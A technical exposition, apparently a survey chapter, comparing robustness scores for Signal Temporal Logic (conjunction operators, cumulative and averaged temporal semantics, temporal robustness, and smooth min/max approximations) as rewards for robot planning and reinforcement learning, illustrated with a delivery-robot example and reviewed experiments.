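They listed six desirable properties. The two right-hand columns apply their definitions to the minimum and to AGM.

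| Property | Meaning | Minimum | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The sign of the score agrees with whether the conjunction holds | Yes | Yes |
| Idempotence and commutativity | Equal conjuncts give their common value, and order does not matter | Yes | Yes |
| Weak smoothness | The score never jumps, and its slopes change continuously wherever a single conjunct is the worst | Yes | No |
| Shadow-lifting | When all conjuncts are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the score | No | Yes |
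| Min/max boundedness | The score lies between the worst and the best conjunct | Yes | Yes |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying every conjunct by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number | Yes | No |

One entry differs from Varnai and Dimarogonas's table, which marks the minimum as failing weak smoothness. The minimum passes under their written definition, so it lacks only shadow-lifting. Where a single conjunct is the smallest, the minimum equals that conjunct, so its slopes with respect to the conjuncts are constant. Its kinks all occur at ties, which the definition exempts.

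Idempotence limits how much shadow-lifting can raise the score when one conjunct improves. If all M conjuncts are equal and each rises by the same small amount, the score must rise by that amount. If the operator is smooth there, each conjunct contributes an equal share by symmetry, so raising only one raises the score by 1/M of that conjunct's increase. With ten tied conjuncts, the score rises by a tenth of the improvement in one.

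Scale-invariance does not protect a score against mixed units, because it applies only when all the margins are rescaled by the same factor. AGM is not scale-invariant. If we divide the margins {1, 10, 10, 10, 10} by 10, its score becomes 0.775 instead of 0.682, which is a tenth of the original score.

Varnai and Dimarogonas deliberately left associativity off the list. In ordinary logic, "A and (B and C)" means the same as "(A and B) and C", but a score that is idempotent and has shadow-lifting can't be associative. If grouping made no difference, idempotence would reduce both {1, 1, 1.1} and {1, 1.1, 1.1} to {1, 1.1}, so they would get the same score. But shadow-lifting requires the set with two improved values to score higher.

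Software often parses a long conjunction as a chain of pairs, and under AGM the grouping changes the reward. The values 0.1, 0.1 and 1 score 0.34 when combined all at once, 0.48 if the program pairs the two 0.1s first, and 0.28 if it pairs a 0.1 with the 1 first. A program should therefore collect all the conjuncts of a chain into one list before it computes the score.

### Why no operator can be perfectly smooth

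Weak smoothness allows kinks at ties. Varnai and Dimarogonas settled for it because they proved that no operator is sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Two conjuncts are enough for the proof. Let A(ρ₁, ρ₂) be the score, and suppose that A has all three properties.

1. Let ρ₁ = 0 and let ρ₂ be any positive number. If ρ₁ drops slightly below zero the conjunction fails, so the score is negative. At zero and above, the score cannot be negative. Since a smooth score has no jumps, A(0, ρ₂) = 0.
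2. This holds for every positive ρ₂, so the score is flat as we move away from (0, 0) by raising ρ₂ alone. Its slope in that direction is 0. The same argument with the conjuncts swapped gives a slope of 0 when we raise ρ₁ alone.
3. A smooth function whose slopes are both 0 at a point is flat there in every direction. If both conjuncts rise from 0 to a tiny ε, the score must therefore grow by much less than ε.
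4. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

If an operator that combines two requirements is sound and idempotent, it is not differentiable at the point where both requirements have zero robustness.

### Why meeting all six properties makes the score fall

An operator can have all six properties only if its score sometimes falls when a requirement improves. When one conjunct stays at −1 and the other rises from −1, the score starts at −1 because of idempotence, then rises because of shadow-lifting. It must later fall back towards −1, for two reasons that work together.

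Near the boundary between satisfaction and violation, a differentiable score must approximately equal the robustness of the worst conjunct. Suppose the worst conjunct has robustness r, a small positive or negative number, and the other has robustness 1. The score is 0 at r = 0, and boundedness keeps it at or above r on both sides of zero. If the score is differentiable at r = 0, its slope there must be exactly 1, so the score is approximately r when r is small.

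Scale-invariance extends this to large differences. A(−1, 1000) equals 1000 × A(−0.001, 1), which is approximately 1000 × (−0.001) = −1. The score started at −1 and rose, but it approaches −1 again as the other conjunct grows without limit, so it must fall at some point.

The minimum avoids this because it never rises in the first place. Mehdipour and colleagues prove that AGM avoids it too, because raising a conjunct never lowers the AGM score. This is possible because AGM lacks weak smoothness and scale-invariance.

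### An operator with all six properties

Varnai and Dimarogonas constructed an operator that has all six properties. It is a weighted average in which the worst conjunct has the most weight. Let ρmin be the worst value, and measure how far each conjunct is above it, relative to the size of ρmin:

dᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρmin) / |ρmin|

The worst conjunct has d = 0. Each conjunct gets the weight wᵢ = e^(−ν dᵢ), where ν is a positive number that the designer chooses. The score is then

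(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_M v_M) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)

where vᵢ is ρᵢ itself if ρmin is positive, and ρmin × e^(−dᵢ) if ρmin is negative. If ρmin is 0, so is the score. The substitute value for the negative case is always below zero, which stops well-satisfied conjuncts from pulling a failed conjunction up to a positive score.

With ν = 3 and one conjunct fixed at −1, a second conjunct at −0.7 has d = 0.3, weight e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.407, and substitute value −e^(−0.3) ≈ −0.741. The score is (−1 − 0.407 × 0.741) / 1.407 ≈ −0.93. If the second conjunct rises to 0, its weight drops to 0.050 and its substitute value becomes −0.368, so the score falls to about −0.97.

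| Other conjunct | −1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| AGM | −1 | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| New operator, ν = 3 | −1 | −0.960 | −0.925 | −0.928 | −0.970 | −0.998 |

The new operator stays much closer to the minimum than AGM does. Its score peaks at about −0.92 when the other conjunct is near −0.63, and any further improvement in that conjunct lowers the agent's reward.

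The effect is small, but it can make a collision score higher than a safe trajectory. Suppose a closed door keeps the delivery robot 2 m from the goal, so its goal margin can't exceed −1. If the robot bumps into the person, its clearance margin is −0.5 and the new operator gives −0.928. If it stays 0.8 m from the person, its clearance margin is 0.3 and the new operator gives a lower score, −0.986. The minimum gives −1 in both cases, and AGM correctly ranks the safe trajectory higher, at −0.5 against −0.75 for the collision.

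The same thing happens on a smaller scale after the robot succeeds. With margins of 0.4 and 0.3, the delivery robot scores 0.327, but if it finishes exactly on the goal, it scores only 0.301. Capping both margins at 0.3 m, as in the previous section, fixes this case because two margins of 0.3 score 0.3, but it doesn't help the robot at the closed door.

A larger ν reduces both the distortion and the benefit. With ν = 10, the collision scores −0.997 and the safe trajectory almost exactly −1, but the operator is then nearly the same as the minimum. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) prove that it converges to the minimum as ν grows, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. An earlier stage of that work, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), found that the published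 proof of shadow-lifting covered only one of two non-trivial cases, and filled the gap. The operator therefore has the property that Varnai and Dimarogonas claimed, but whether that property helps an agent learn is an empirical question.

### Testing the operators on a learning task

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the minimum, AGM and their own operator on a simulated robot that moves in a plane at a speed of at most 1. The robot starts halfway between two small circular regions and has to keep returning to both:

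always[0,6] (eventually[0,4] region 1 **and** eventually[0,4] region 2)

with time in seconds. They also required a robustness of at least 0.05 and wanted the robot to use as little control effort as possible. The search could settle on either of two solutions, but one of them was infeasible. It needed the robot to cover the 1.11 units between the regions in one second, slightly more than its speed limit allows.

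The learning algorithm was a form of path-integral policy search. In each iteration, it ran a batch of random variations on the current policy, scored the resulting trajectories, and moved the policy towards the variations that scored best. The cost combined control effort with a penalty for negative robustness. A separate feedback controller could guide exploration by trying to keep each predicate's margin above a limit that changed over time. Varnai and Dimarogonas tested strong, weak and no guidance, with 25 runs for each combination of guidance and operator. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a feasible solution.

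| Operator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among the successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task in 20 to 25% fewer iterations than the minimum operator. The operators produce scores on different scales, but the comparison is fair because all of them are sound, so their scores turn positive for the same trajectories.

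The new operator therefore helps only with speed, and only when the search is already heading for the right solution. Without guidance, the minimum succeeded in 21 of 25 runs and the new operator in 15 of 25. That gap could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.11), but the results give no evidence that lifting the shadow made the search more reliable. The speed figure for this setting also leaves out the ten runs in which the new operator failed.

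The gap between AGM and the others is too large to be chance, at least with weak guidance, where AGM succeeded in 7 of 25 runs and the others succeeded in all 25. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the jump at the boundary may disrupt learning, and that AGM may reward improvements so strongly that the search settles early on the infeasible solution. They did not test either explanation, and neither obviously explains why AGM did worse with weak guidance than with none.

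The formula's "and" joins only two conjuncts, but in this framework "always" and "eventually" use the same operator over time steps. With a step of 0.02 seconds, they cover about 300 and 200 steps respectively, so most of the combining in this task is over time. The results may therefore reflect how the operators treat a long series of moments more than how they trade off separate requirements.

The experiment shows that the choice of operator matters on one small task, and that a score designed for good behaviour under noise can be bad to learn from. It can't establish a ranking of the operators because it used only one formula, one simple robot, one learning algorithm and one value of ν, with no obstacles and no safety requirement that could conflict with reaching a goal. Varnai and Dimarogonas call their results preliminary and ask for tests on a wider range of tasks.

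### Later operators

Later designs give up different properties. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) accepts one-sided soundness to keep the measure fully smooth, so a trajectory that satisfies the specification may score below zero.

Uzun and colleagues keep both soundness and smoothness, so by the impossibility result their operator can't be idempotent. For two conjuncts with positive values, the simplest version gives a score of (ε² + ρ₁²ρ₂²)^(1/4) − √ε, where ε is a small positive constant. With ε = 0.01, two values of 1 score 0.90, two values of 0.1 score only 0.019, and two values of 0.01 score practically zero. An agent that has only just satisfied both requirements therefore gets almost no signal to build a safety margin. When a requirement fails, the score depends only on the violated conjuncts, as with AGM, but without AGM's jump at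 the boundary.

They tested this operator on planned trajectories for a quadrotor and a landing rocket, where the optimiser has a model of the system and can compute the gradient of the score. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends the approach to continuous time, again for trajectory planning. These results show that the operator works for an optimiser that follows exact gradients, but not how it behaves for an agent that estimates the value of its actions from noisy experience.

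Planners can also avoid shadowing without redefining "and". In *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) plan the movements of two robot arms that share a hand-off zone. They give the optimiser a separate constraint for each conjunct, so no conjunct can hide another. Within each constraint, they use a smooth approximation whose slope is exactly zero for every input far enough from the one that decides the value. A learning agent would lose information this way, but the planner has fewer derivatives to compute, and its solves ran up to 27 times faster than with a common alternative.

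An agent that learns from a single reward needs its requirements combined into one number. With two or three conjuncts on comparable scales, the minimum with capped margins is a reasonable first choice, since it was the most reliable option in the one direct comparison above and making a requirement worse never raises the score. An operator with shadow-lifting is worth trying if training stalls while several conjuncts have similarly low scores. The designer should record every conjunct separately during training, because the combined score doesn't show which requirement has stopped improving.

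## Scoring behaviour over time

Under the standard semantics, "always" keeps the worst moment in its interval and "eventually" keeps the best. The other moments can change freely without affecting the score, unless one of them becomes the new worst or best. Suppose two robots have five steps to reach a goal, with these goal margins:

- brief visit: −1, −1, 0.5, −1, −1
- long stay: −1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4

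The maximum is higher for the brief visit, at 0.5 against 0.4, while the sum of the positive margins is higher for the long stay, at 1.6 against 0.5. Both robots satisfy "Eventually[0,4] goal", which requires only one moment at the goal. But a designer whose robot has to hand over a parcel probably wants the long stay, which also leaves more room for a delay or a push. Several researchers have changed the rules for the temporal operators to express preferences like this, and most of these changes also alter what the formula requires.

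### Adding up the good moments

Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, split each margin f into a positive part, max(0, f), and a negative part, min(0, f). They then compute two separate scores for the formula, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. The main change is to "eventually":

ρ⁺(eventually[a,b] φ, t) = sum of ρ⁺(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b

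"And" and "always" still take the minimum. A single sum would not work because bad moments would cancel good ones, so the brief visit above would score −3.5 even though the robot reached the goal.

In one example, a signal has to enter the range from 1 to 3 at some point in steps 0 to 10. Two signals reach the middle of the range, so both have a standard robustness of 1. The signal that arrives earlier and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, and the other has 2.5.

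The positive score has one-sided soundness, because it is above zero exactly when the standard robustness is. Haghighi and colleagues give no soundness theorem for the negative score, which can be below zero even when the specification is satisfied. For example, the delivery robot reaches the goal in time, but its negative goal margins add up to −3 − 2 − 1 = −6.

They say that their "eventually" comes to mean "as soon as possible". As a result, "always φ" and "not eventually not φ" no longer get the same score. Scoring "always clearance" in the second form would add up the positive clearance margins, so the total could be positive even if the robot hit someone at one step. They therefore exclude formulas that put "not" in front of "eventually".

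The positive score is also zero whenever the formula fails, so an untrained agent would learn no more from it than from a pass-or-fail reward. Haghighi and colleagues avoid this in their planner by optimising in three stages. They maximise a smooth version of standard robustness until it turns positive, then maximise the cumulative score, and finally reduce the control cost until the cumulative score falls to a chosen limit. A reward could do something similar by using standard robustness while the formula fails and the cumulative score once it holds, with the two parts meeting at zero so that the reward doesn't jump.

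Summing also changes the scale, which matters when "and" takes a minimum. The delivery robot's positive goal margins add up to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, but its worst clearance margin is 0.3, so its cumulative score is 0.3. If the designer caps clearance at 0.3 m, the score cannot exceed 0.3, and staying longer at the goal does not raise it. Dividing the sum by the five steps gives 0.12, so a longer stay raises the score again, but the score no longer measures how large a disturbance, in metres, the robot can tolerate.

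Haghighi and colleagues tested their cumulative score on planned trajectories. In one task, two vehicles had to visit either of two regions within 6 seconds, reach a third region within 4 more seconds and stay there for 2 seconds, while avoiding an obstacle and each other. Computing the paths took 18.3 seconds with the cumulative score and 13.4 seconds with standard robustness. In the plots, the vehicles arrive sooner and stay longer with the cumulative score, but the comparison doesn't include arrival times.

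The other task gives a clearer result. A simple linear system had to visit each of two regions at least once in every 4 steps. The controller that maximised standard robustness visited both regions but did not stay in either, while the cumulative controller stayed as long as it could. When Haghighi and colleagues added random disturbances, the cumulative controller satisfied the formula in 44.9% of simulations and the standard one in 10.5%. They report a margin of error of 1 percentage point, which seems too small for samples of 328 and 273 runs. The usual formula gives margins of about 5 and 4 points, which are still far smaller than the difference between the controllers.

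### Averaging the "always" operator

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, leave "eventually" as a maximum and change "always" to an average:

A(always[a,b] φ, t) = average of A(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b

To score "φ₁ until φ₂", they average the score of φ₁ up to each possible time for φ₂, then take the mean of that average and the score of φ₂ at that time. The final score is the highest of these means.

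A positive score no longer guarantees satisfaction. If the delivery robot passes 0.1 m from the person at step 2 instead of 0.8 m, its clearance margins are 1.5, 0.7, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.66. The best goal margin is still 0.4, so the whole formula scores min(0.4, 0.66) = 0.4. The original, safe trajectory has an average clearance margin of 0.8 and also scores 0.4, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from the one that breaks the safety requirement.

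A negative score does guarantee a violation when "not" applies only to predicates, because an average is never below the minimum. For a reward, it would be more useful if a positive score guaranteed that the rules were satisfied. Instead, an agent required to always keep clear can earn a positive score by keeping clear only on average.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas solve this by constraining every relevant margin to be at least zero and using the average only to choose among trajectories that satisfy the formula. A planner with a model of the system can enforce such constraints, but an agent that receives only the averaged reward can't.

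Their example of a water tank shows what averaging gains and loses. The water level had to be at least 1 from 144 to 216 seconds and again from 372 to 444 seconds, with a limited total amount of pumping. They compared the plans in two ways:

| Plan maximises | Sum of positive margins | Robustness degree |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | 5.12 | 0 |
| Standard robustness | 3.01 | 0.215 |

The averaging plan keeps the water higher most of the time but lets it fall to exactly 1 at 216 seconds, where any further drop would break the requirement. Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest using standard robustness for safety-critical systems and the average for soft requirements.

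The main advantage of averaging is speed. A simpler version fixes in advance the step at which each "eventually" must come true. The robot can then no longer choose when to meet the condition before its deadline, but a fast solver can handle formulas without "or". In a simulation, three agents had to stay inside a square while each visited two assigned regions every 1 to 3 seconds. The formula had 36 predicates, and each planning step took 0.076 seconds on average. A toolbox that used mixed-integer programming, a slower method that searches over yes-or-no choices, had found no solution after 30 minutes.

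The resulting trajectory had a robustness of 0.324, compared with 0.005 when the planner enforced the constraints without maximising a robustness score. This shows the benefit of maximising some form of robustness, but the study did not include a run on this task that maximised standard robustness.

### Averages in continuous time

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, extend the arithmetic-geometric mean, described above for conjunctions, to continuous time. They first scale every margin to lie between −1 and 1. If η(τ) is the score of φ at time τ, the rules are:

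| Formula | When satisfied | When violated |
|---|---|---|
| always[a,b] φ | exp( average of ln(1 + η(τ)) ) − 1 | average of min(η(τ), 0) |
| eventually[a,b] φ | average of max(η(τ), 0) | 1 − exp( average of ln(1 − η(τ)) ) |

Each average is an integral over the interval divided by the interval's length, b − a. The score is sound, although a score of zero is inconclusive, and "always φ" gets the same score as "not eventually not φ". But the size of the score has a different meaning, because "eventually" now rewards arriving early and staying long, and "always" rewards a good margin throughout the interval.

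In continuous time, the geometric mean gives a brief near-violation very little weight, although Mehdipour and colleagues argue that it makes "always" sensitive to a single such moment. If a robot's scaled clearance is 0.5 for 20 seconds, except for 0.1 seconds when it falls almost to zero, the score drops only from 0.5 to 0.497. If the robot instead hits something for those 0.1 seconds, with a scaled margin of −0.5, the score is −0.0025. The score therefore barely falls as the robot nears a collision, then drops abruptly to just below zero when the margin becomes negative.

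One example compares two systems that must exceed a value of 1.2 at some point. Both peak at 1.5, so both have a standard robustness of 0.3, but the one that stays above the threshold much longer gets a much higher average score. The other rises above the threshold so briefly that sampling fewer than 15 times per second would miss it. The risk of missing such events is a reason to work in continuous time whichever score the designer uses.

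They also used the score to search for failures in a model of a car's automatic transmission. Engine speed had to stay below 4,000 revolutions per minute and car speed below 100 for 30 seconds. Minimising standard robustness found the first failure in 23 seconds. Minimising the average score took 27 seconds, but then led to a more severe failure, in which both quantities stayed above their limits for longer. Some of the difference may come from scaling rather than averaging, because the standard score used raw units and was therefore dominated by engine speed.

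In a control task, two agents each had to visit their own region between 5 and 15 seconds, then meet in a third region between 15 and 20 seconds. Agent 1 stayed in its region from 7.35 to 12.9 seconds, and agent 2 stayed in its region from 8.9 to 14.2 seconds. They reached the third region at 16.35 and 16.4 seconds, or at 18.2 and 17.1 seconds with an obstacle in the way. The formula did not require the early arrivals or the long stays, so they show how the score changes behaviour, although the study does not repeat the task with standard robustness for comparison.

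### Measuring tolerance to timing errors

None of these scores says how late a robot can be. Temporal robustness, which Donzé and Maler introduced, measures this in time steps. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, give a version for discrete time:

1. At each step, check whether the predicate is true.
2. Count how many further steps in a row it keeps the same truth value. Counting back in time gives the left time robustness, and counting forward gives the right.
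3. Make the count negative if the predicate is false.
4. Combine the counts with the usual minimum and maximum rules.

For example, if a predicate is true, true, false, true, true, true, false, false at steps 0 to 7, its right time robustness is 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0. Rodionova and colleagues prove that a positive value means satisfaction and a negative value means violation. Zero can mean either, since the value is 0 both at step 5, where the predicate is true, and at step 7, where it is false.

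The left version measures tolerance to delay, because a late trajectory has the values the original had a few steps earlier. The delivery robot is at the goal at steps 3 and 4, so "eventually goal" has a left time robustness of 1. If the robot waits at its starting point before it sets off, its clearance also holds during the delay, so the whole formula has a value of 1, which means the robot can start one step late but not two.

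The start and end of the recording need special handling. At step 0 there are no earlier steps to count, so the left value of "always clearance" would be 0 without an assumption about the past. Repeating the first state backwards in time, as if the robot had been waiting there, avoids this.

The rules can also understate how much delay is harmless. The brief visit at the start of this section has a left time robustness of 0 because the robot is at the goal for only one step, yet the robot could start two steps late and still arrive by the deadline. For "eventually", the rules reward the longest unbroken stay rather than the time left before the deadline. Distance also has no effect, so a robot 1 cm inside the goal region gets the same value as one at its centre.

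Left and right time robustness each measure tolerance to time shifts in only one direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) defines a measure that allows some predicates to shift earlier while others shift later. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes delaying all parts of a signal together from delaying each part by a different amount. The tolerance to a common shift is never smaller than the tolerance to separate shifts.

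The distinction matters if the person near the delivery robot is walking. Shifting the clearance predicate by two steps delays both the robot and the person. If only the robot is late, it meets the person somewhere else, and the distances between them change. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) makes the same objection to earlier methods, that shifting predicates does not always correspond to shifting the trajectory.

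Temporal robustness changes in whole time steps, so it often stays the same when a trajectory changes slightly. Rodionova and colleagues therefore use mixed-integer programming instead of following gradients. Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't need the gradient of the reward, but long stretches with the same reward can still slow their learning.

### Training an agent to tolerate delays

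Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with two objectives. One maximises the probability that the left time robustness is at least δ steps. The other maximises the expected value of the worst robustness over all delays of up to δ steps:

ρ_δ = min of the robustness after a delay of d steps, over d = 0, 1, …, δ

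With the person standing still, the delivery robot's robustness is 0.3 with no delay, 0.2 with a delay of one step and −1 with a delay of two. So ρ₁ is 0.2 and ρ₂ is −1. The score is sound in only one direction, because it can be negative when a delayed copy fails even if the original trajectory succeeds. It is also simple to compute, since a program can shift the trajectory and reuse its ordinary robustness code.

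Wang and colleagues used Q-learning to train a simulated warehouse robot on a grid, giving the agent its current state and a short history of past states. In the reaching task, the robot had to get to a storage area and stay there for 2 steps, all within 14 steps. In the patrol task, it had to visit two loading stations every 3 steps. They trained each policy for 10,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 trajectories.

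| Task and objective | Satisfied formula | Also tolerated δ steps of delay | Mean robustness | Mean temporal robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, probability (δ = 2) | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 | 8.782 |
| Reaching, worst case (δ = 2) | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 | 8.154 |
| Patrol, probability (δ = 1) | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 | −3.76 |
| Patrol, worst case (δ = 1) | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 | −3.626 |

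In the reaching task, the robot took the shortest path and stayed until the end, although the formula required it to stay for only 2 steps. The worst-case objective also drew it to the centre of the storage area. In the patrol task, the robot left each station immediately, because lingering would have made it late for the other station.

Wang and colleagues consider the difference between the two objectives insignificant because their approximation makes the two rewards numerically similar. Judging by the learning curves, including distance may speed up training on the patrol task.

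The averages for the patrol task also show a problem with using mean temporal robustness as an objective. About 65% of trajectories satisfied the formula, so their values were zero or higher. For the overall mean to be −3.76, the failures must have averaged −10.7 or lower. An agent that maximised this mean might shorten failures instead of making them less frequent.

The experiment shows that Q-learning can optimise these objectives on small grids. We can't tell from it whether the objectives make a robot more tolerant of delay, because Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on ordinary robustness. They also calculated the tolerance from recorded trajectories, without simulating any delays.

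### Choosing between early, lasting and punctual behaviour

The two robots from the start of this section get the following scores for "eventually goal". The average uses the five samples in place of the integral.

| Score | Brief visit | Long stay |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (standard semantics) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum of positive margins (Haghighi and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Average of positive margins (Mehdipour and colleagues) | 0.1 | 0.32 |
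| Left time robustness (Rodionova and colleagues) | 0 steps | 3 steps |
| Worst case, delay up to 2 steps (Wang and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Worst case, delay up to 3 steps (Wang and colleagues) | −1 | 0.4 |

The sum is a poor choice if the robot should arrive early and may then leave, because it rewards early arrival only if the robot stays. A one-step visit with a margin of 0.4 scores the same at step 1 as at step 4. A tighter deadline, such as "eventually[0,2] goal", requires early arrival directly. The worst case over delays also works, because it rewards the robot for arriving with time to spare, even if it visits for only one step.

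A designer who needs the robot to stay for a fixed time should write that requirement into the formula, which keeps the standard semantics and its guarantee. For example, "Eventually[0,3] always[0,1] goal" requires two consecutive steps at the goal, and the delivery robot scores 0.2 on it. If the designer would merely prefer the robot to stay as long as possible, the sum or average is suitable, though a summed reward can also teach a robot to linger when it has other work to do.

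A formula for punctual behaviour needs a lower limit on time as well as an upper one. Suppose the delivery robot's loading bay is free only from step 3. The formula then combines the clearance requirement with "eventually[3,4] goal and always[0,2] not goal". The recorded trajectory still scores 0.3. It scores 0.2 if the robot is one step late, and −0.2 if the robot is one step early, because it then enters the bay at step 2. A designer who expects clock errors in both directions should therefore test copies of the trajectory shifted earlier as well as later.

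For a safety requirement such as clearance, the score for "always" should remain the minimum over time. Averaging makes more sense for a requirement such as one on room temperature, where a short dip matters less than a long one.

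## Smoothing the minimum and maximum

The minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs, so the others don't affect the result, and they aren't differentiable at points where a different input becomes the smallest or largest. Many researchers replace them with smooth approximations, which are differentiable everywhere and let every input affect the result. How much this helps depends on how the learning method uses the robustness score.

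### Methods that need a gradient and methods that don't

If a method has a differentiable model of the robot's dynamics, it can compute the gradient of the robustness score with respect to the actions. It simulates a trajectory, computes the score and applies the chain rule. To find an action's effect on the score, it multiplies the action's effect on each later state by that state's effect on the score, then adds up the products. It then changes every action in the direction that raises the score.

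Model-free reinforcement learning works without a model of the dynamics and never differentiates the reward, so kinks do no harm.

*TGPO* (2025), which trains policies on STL tasks, compares its method with baselines that need a differentiable robustness score and others that don't. One baseline trains a policy on the gradient of that score. Another gives robustness as a reward to a reinforcement learning agent with a memory, and a third uses it only to rank candidate policies. The last two would work equally well with a score that has no gradient.

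Kinks occur only at ties, so they are a fairly small problem even for methods that follow gradients. Shadowing is a bigger problem because it sends the whole gradient to one conjunct at one moment. A smooth approximation spreads the credit over more conjuncts and moments, which is the only benefit it can have for a model-free agent.

### Log-sum-exp and the weighted average

The two common approximations both use exponentials of the inputs a₁, …, aₘ. A positive temperature parameter β sets how closely the approximations match the true minimum or maximum.

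| | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ)) | (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)) |
| Weighted average | average of the aᵢ with weights e^(−βaᵢ) | average of the aᵢ with weights e^(βaᵢ) |

For the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with β = 10, the exponentials for the minimum are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Log-sum-exp gives −ln(0.553)/10 ≈ 0.06, a little below the true minimum of 0.1. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the slope of the score with respect to each value, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The smallest value still affects the score most, but raising either of the others now increases it too. The weighted average uses these slopes as weights and gives 0.14, a little above the true minimum.

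Log-sum-exp always underestimates the minimum and overestimates the maximum, by at most ln(m)/β. The error is largest when all the inputs are equal. The weighted average errs in the opposite direction because an average can't lie outside the range of its inputs.

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, bound the weighted average's error for the maximum by

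(a₁ − aₘ) / (1 + e^(β(a₁ − a₂)) / (m − 1))

with the inputs sorted from largest to smallest. This bound is tight when one input is clearly the largest, but it can be very loose otherwise. For the delivery robot's five goal margins at β = 10 it allows an error of 1.19, while the actual error is 0.02.

A simpler bound is ln(m)/β again, or 0.16 here. The log-sum-exp maximum equals the weighted average plus H/β, where H is the entropy of the weights and lies between 0 and ln(m). Since log-sum-exp is never below the true maximum, the weighted average is at most ln(m)/β below the true maximum.

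Each approximation has a side effect that matters for a reward. Log-sum-exp depends on the number of inputs. If the delivery robot stays exactly 0.8 m from the person, its clearance margin is always 0.3. At β = 10, log-sum-exp gives this motion a score of 0.14 over 5 steps and −0.23 over 200 steps, although the robot is equally safe at every step. Sampling the same motion twice as often lowers the score by ln(2)/β. Each step also has less influence on the score as the number of steps grows. With 200 equal margins, the gradient with respect to each one is only 0.005. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026), a method for trajectory optimisation, is designed to give a sound score whose gradient allocation does not depend on the horizon.

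When all inputs are equal, the weighted average returns their value, so it avoids the first problem. Unlike log-sum-exp, however, it can fall when an input increases. For the maximum, the slope with respect to aᵢ is wᵢ(1 + β(aᵢ − A)), where wᵢ is aᵢ's share of the total weight and A is the weighted average. The slope is negative when aᵢ is more than 1/β below A. The delivery robot's goal margins at steps 3 and 4 are 0.2 and 0.4, and their weighted average at β = 10 is about 0.376. If the robot gets 1 cm closer to the goal at step 3, the score falls to about 0.375, because weight shifts from the larger step-4 margin to the step-3 margin, which lowers the average more than the extra 1 cm raises it.

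### Making both errors fall on the safe side

An approximation that overestimates the maximum can score a failure as a success. Suppose the delivery robot has three steps to reach the goal and waits 1.05 m away for all of them. Its goal margin is −0.05 at each step, so it never arrives. At β = 10, the log-sum-exp maximum is −0.05 + ln(3)/10 ≈ +0.06. The weighted average can likewise overestimate the minimum. For clearance margins of −0.02 and 0.1, it gives about +0.008, although the robot came too close to the person.

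Gilpin and colleagues avoid both mistakes by using log-sum-exp for every minimum and the weighted average for every maximum. Both approximations can underestimate the true value but never exceed it, and the minimum or maximum of underestimates is also an underestimate. The formula's score therefore never exceeds its true robustness, so a positive score guarantees that the formula is satisfied, but a negative score doesn't guarantee that it is violated.

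The argument fails if "not" appears in front of a larger formula, because changing the sign turns an underestimate into an overestimate. The designer first has to move every "not" inwards until it applies only to predicates. For example, "not always clearance" becomes "eventually not clearance". This works for any STL formula, with an extra operator for the negation of "until", and the length of the rewritten formula grows only in proportion to that of the original.

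Gilpin and colleagues also prove that their score is asymptotically complete, meaning that for any trajectory, a large enough β brings the smooth score arbitrarily close to the true robustness. So if a trajectory has positive robustness, its smooth score becomes positive once β is large enough. The result does not guarantee that an optimiser will find a satisfying trajectory, even if one exists.

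Gilpin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot. With β = 2, the robot reached its target and its goal quickly and stayed in each for several extra steps, much as it would with an averaging score. In another task, the robot had to pass through a narrow tunnel between two obstacles. The true robustness in the tunnel is small, so a score with a large downward error would make the only route look like a violation. The optimiser found the way through with β = 10, but they could not find a satisfying path with AGM robustness.

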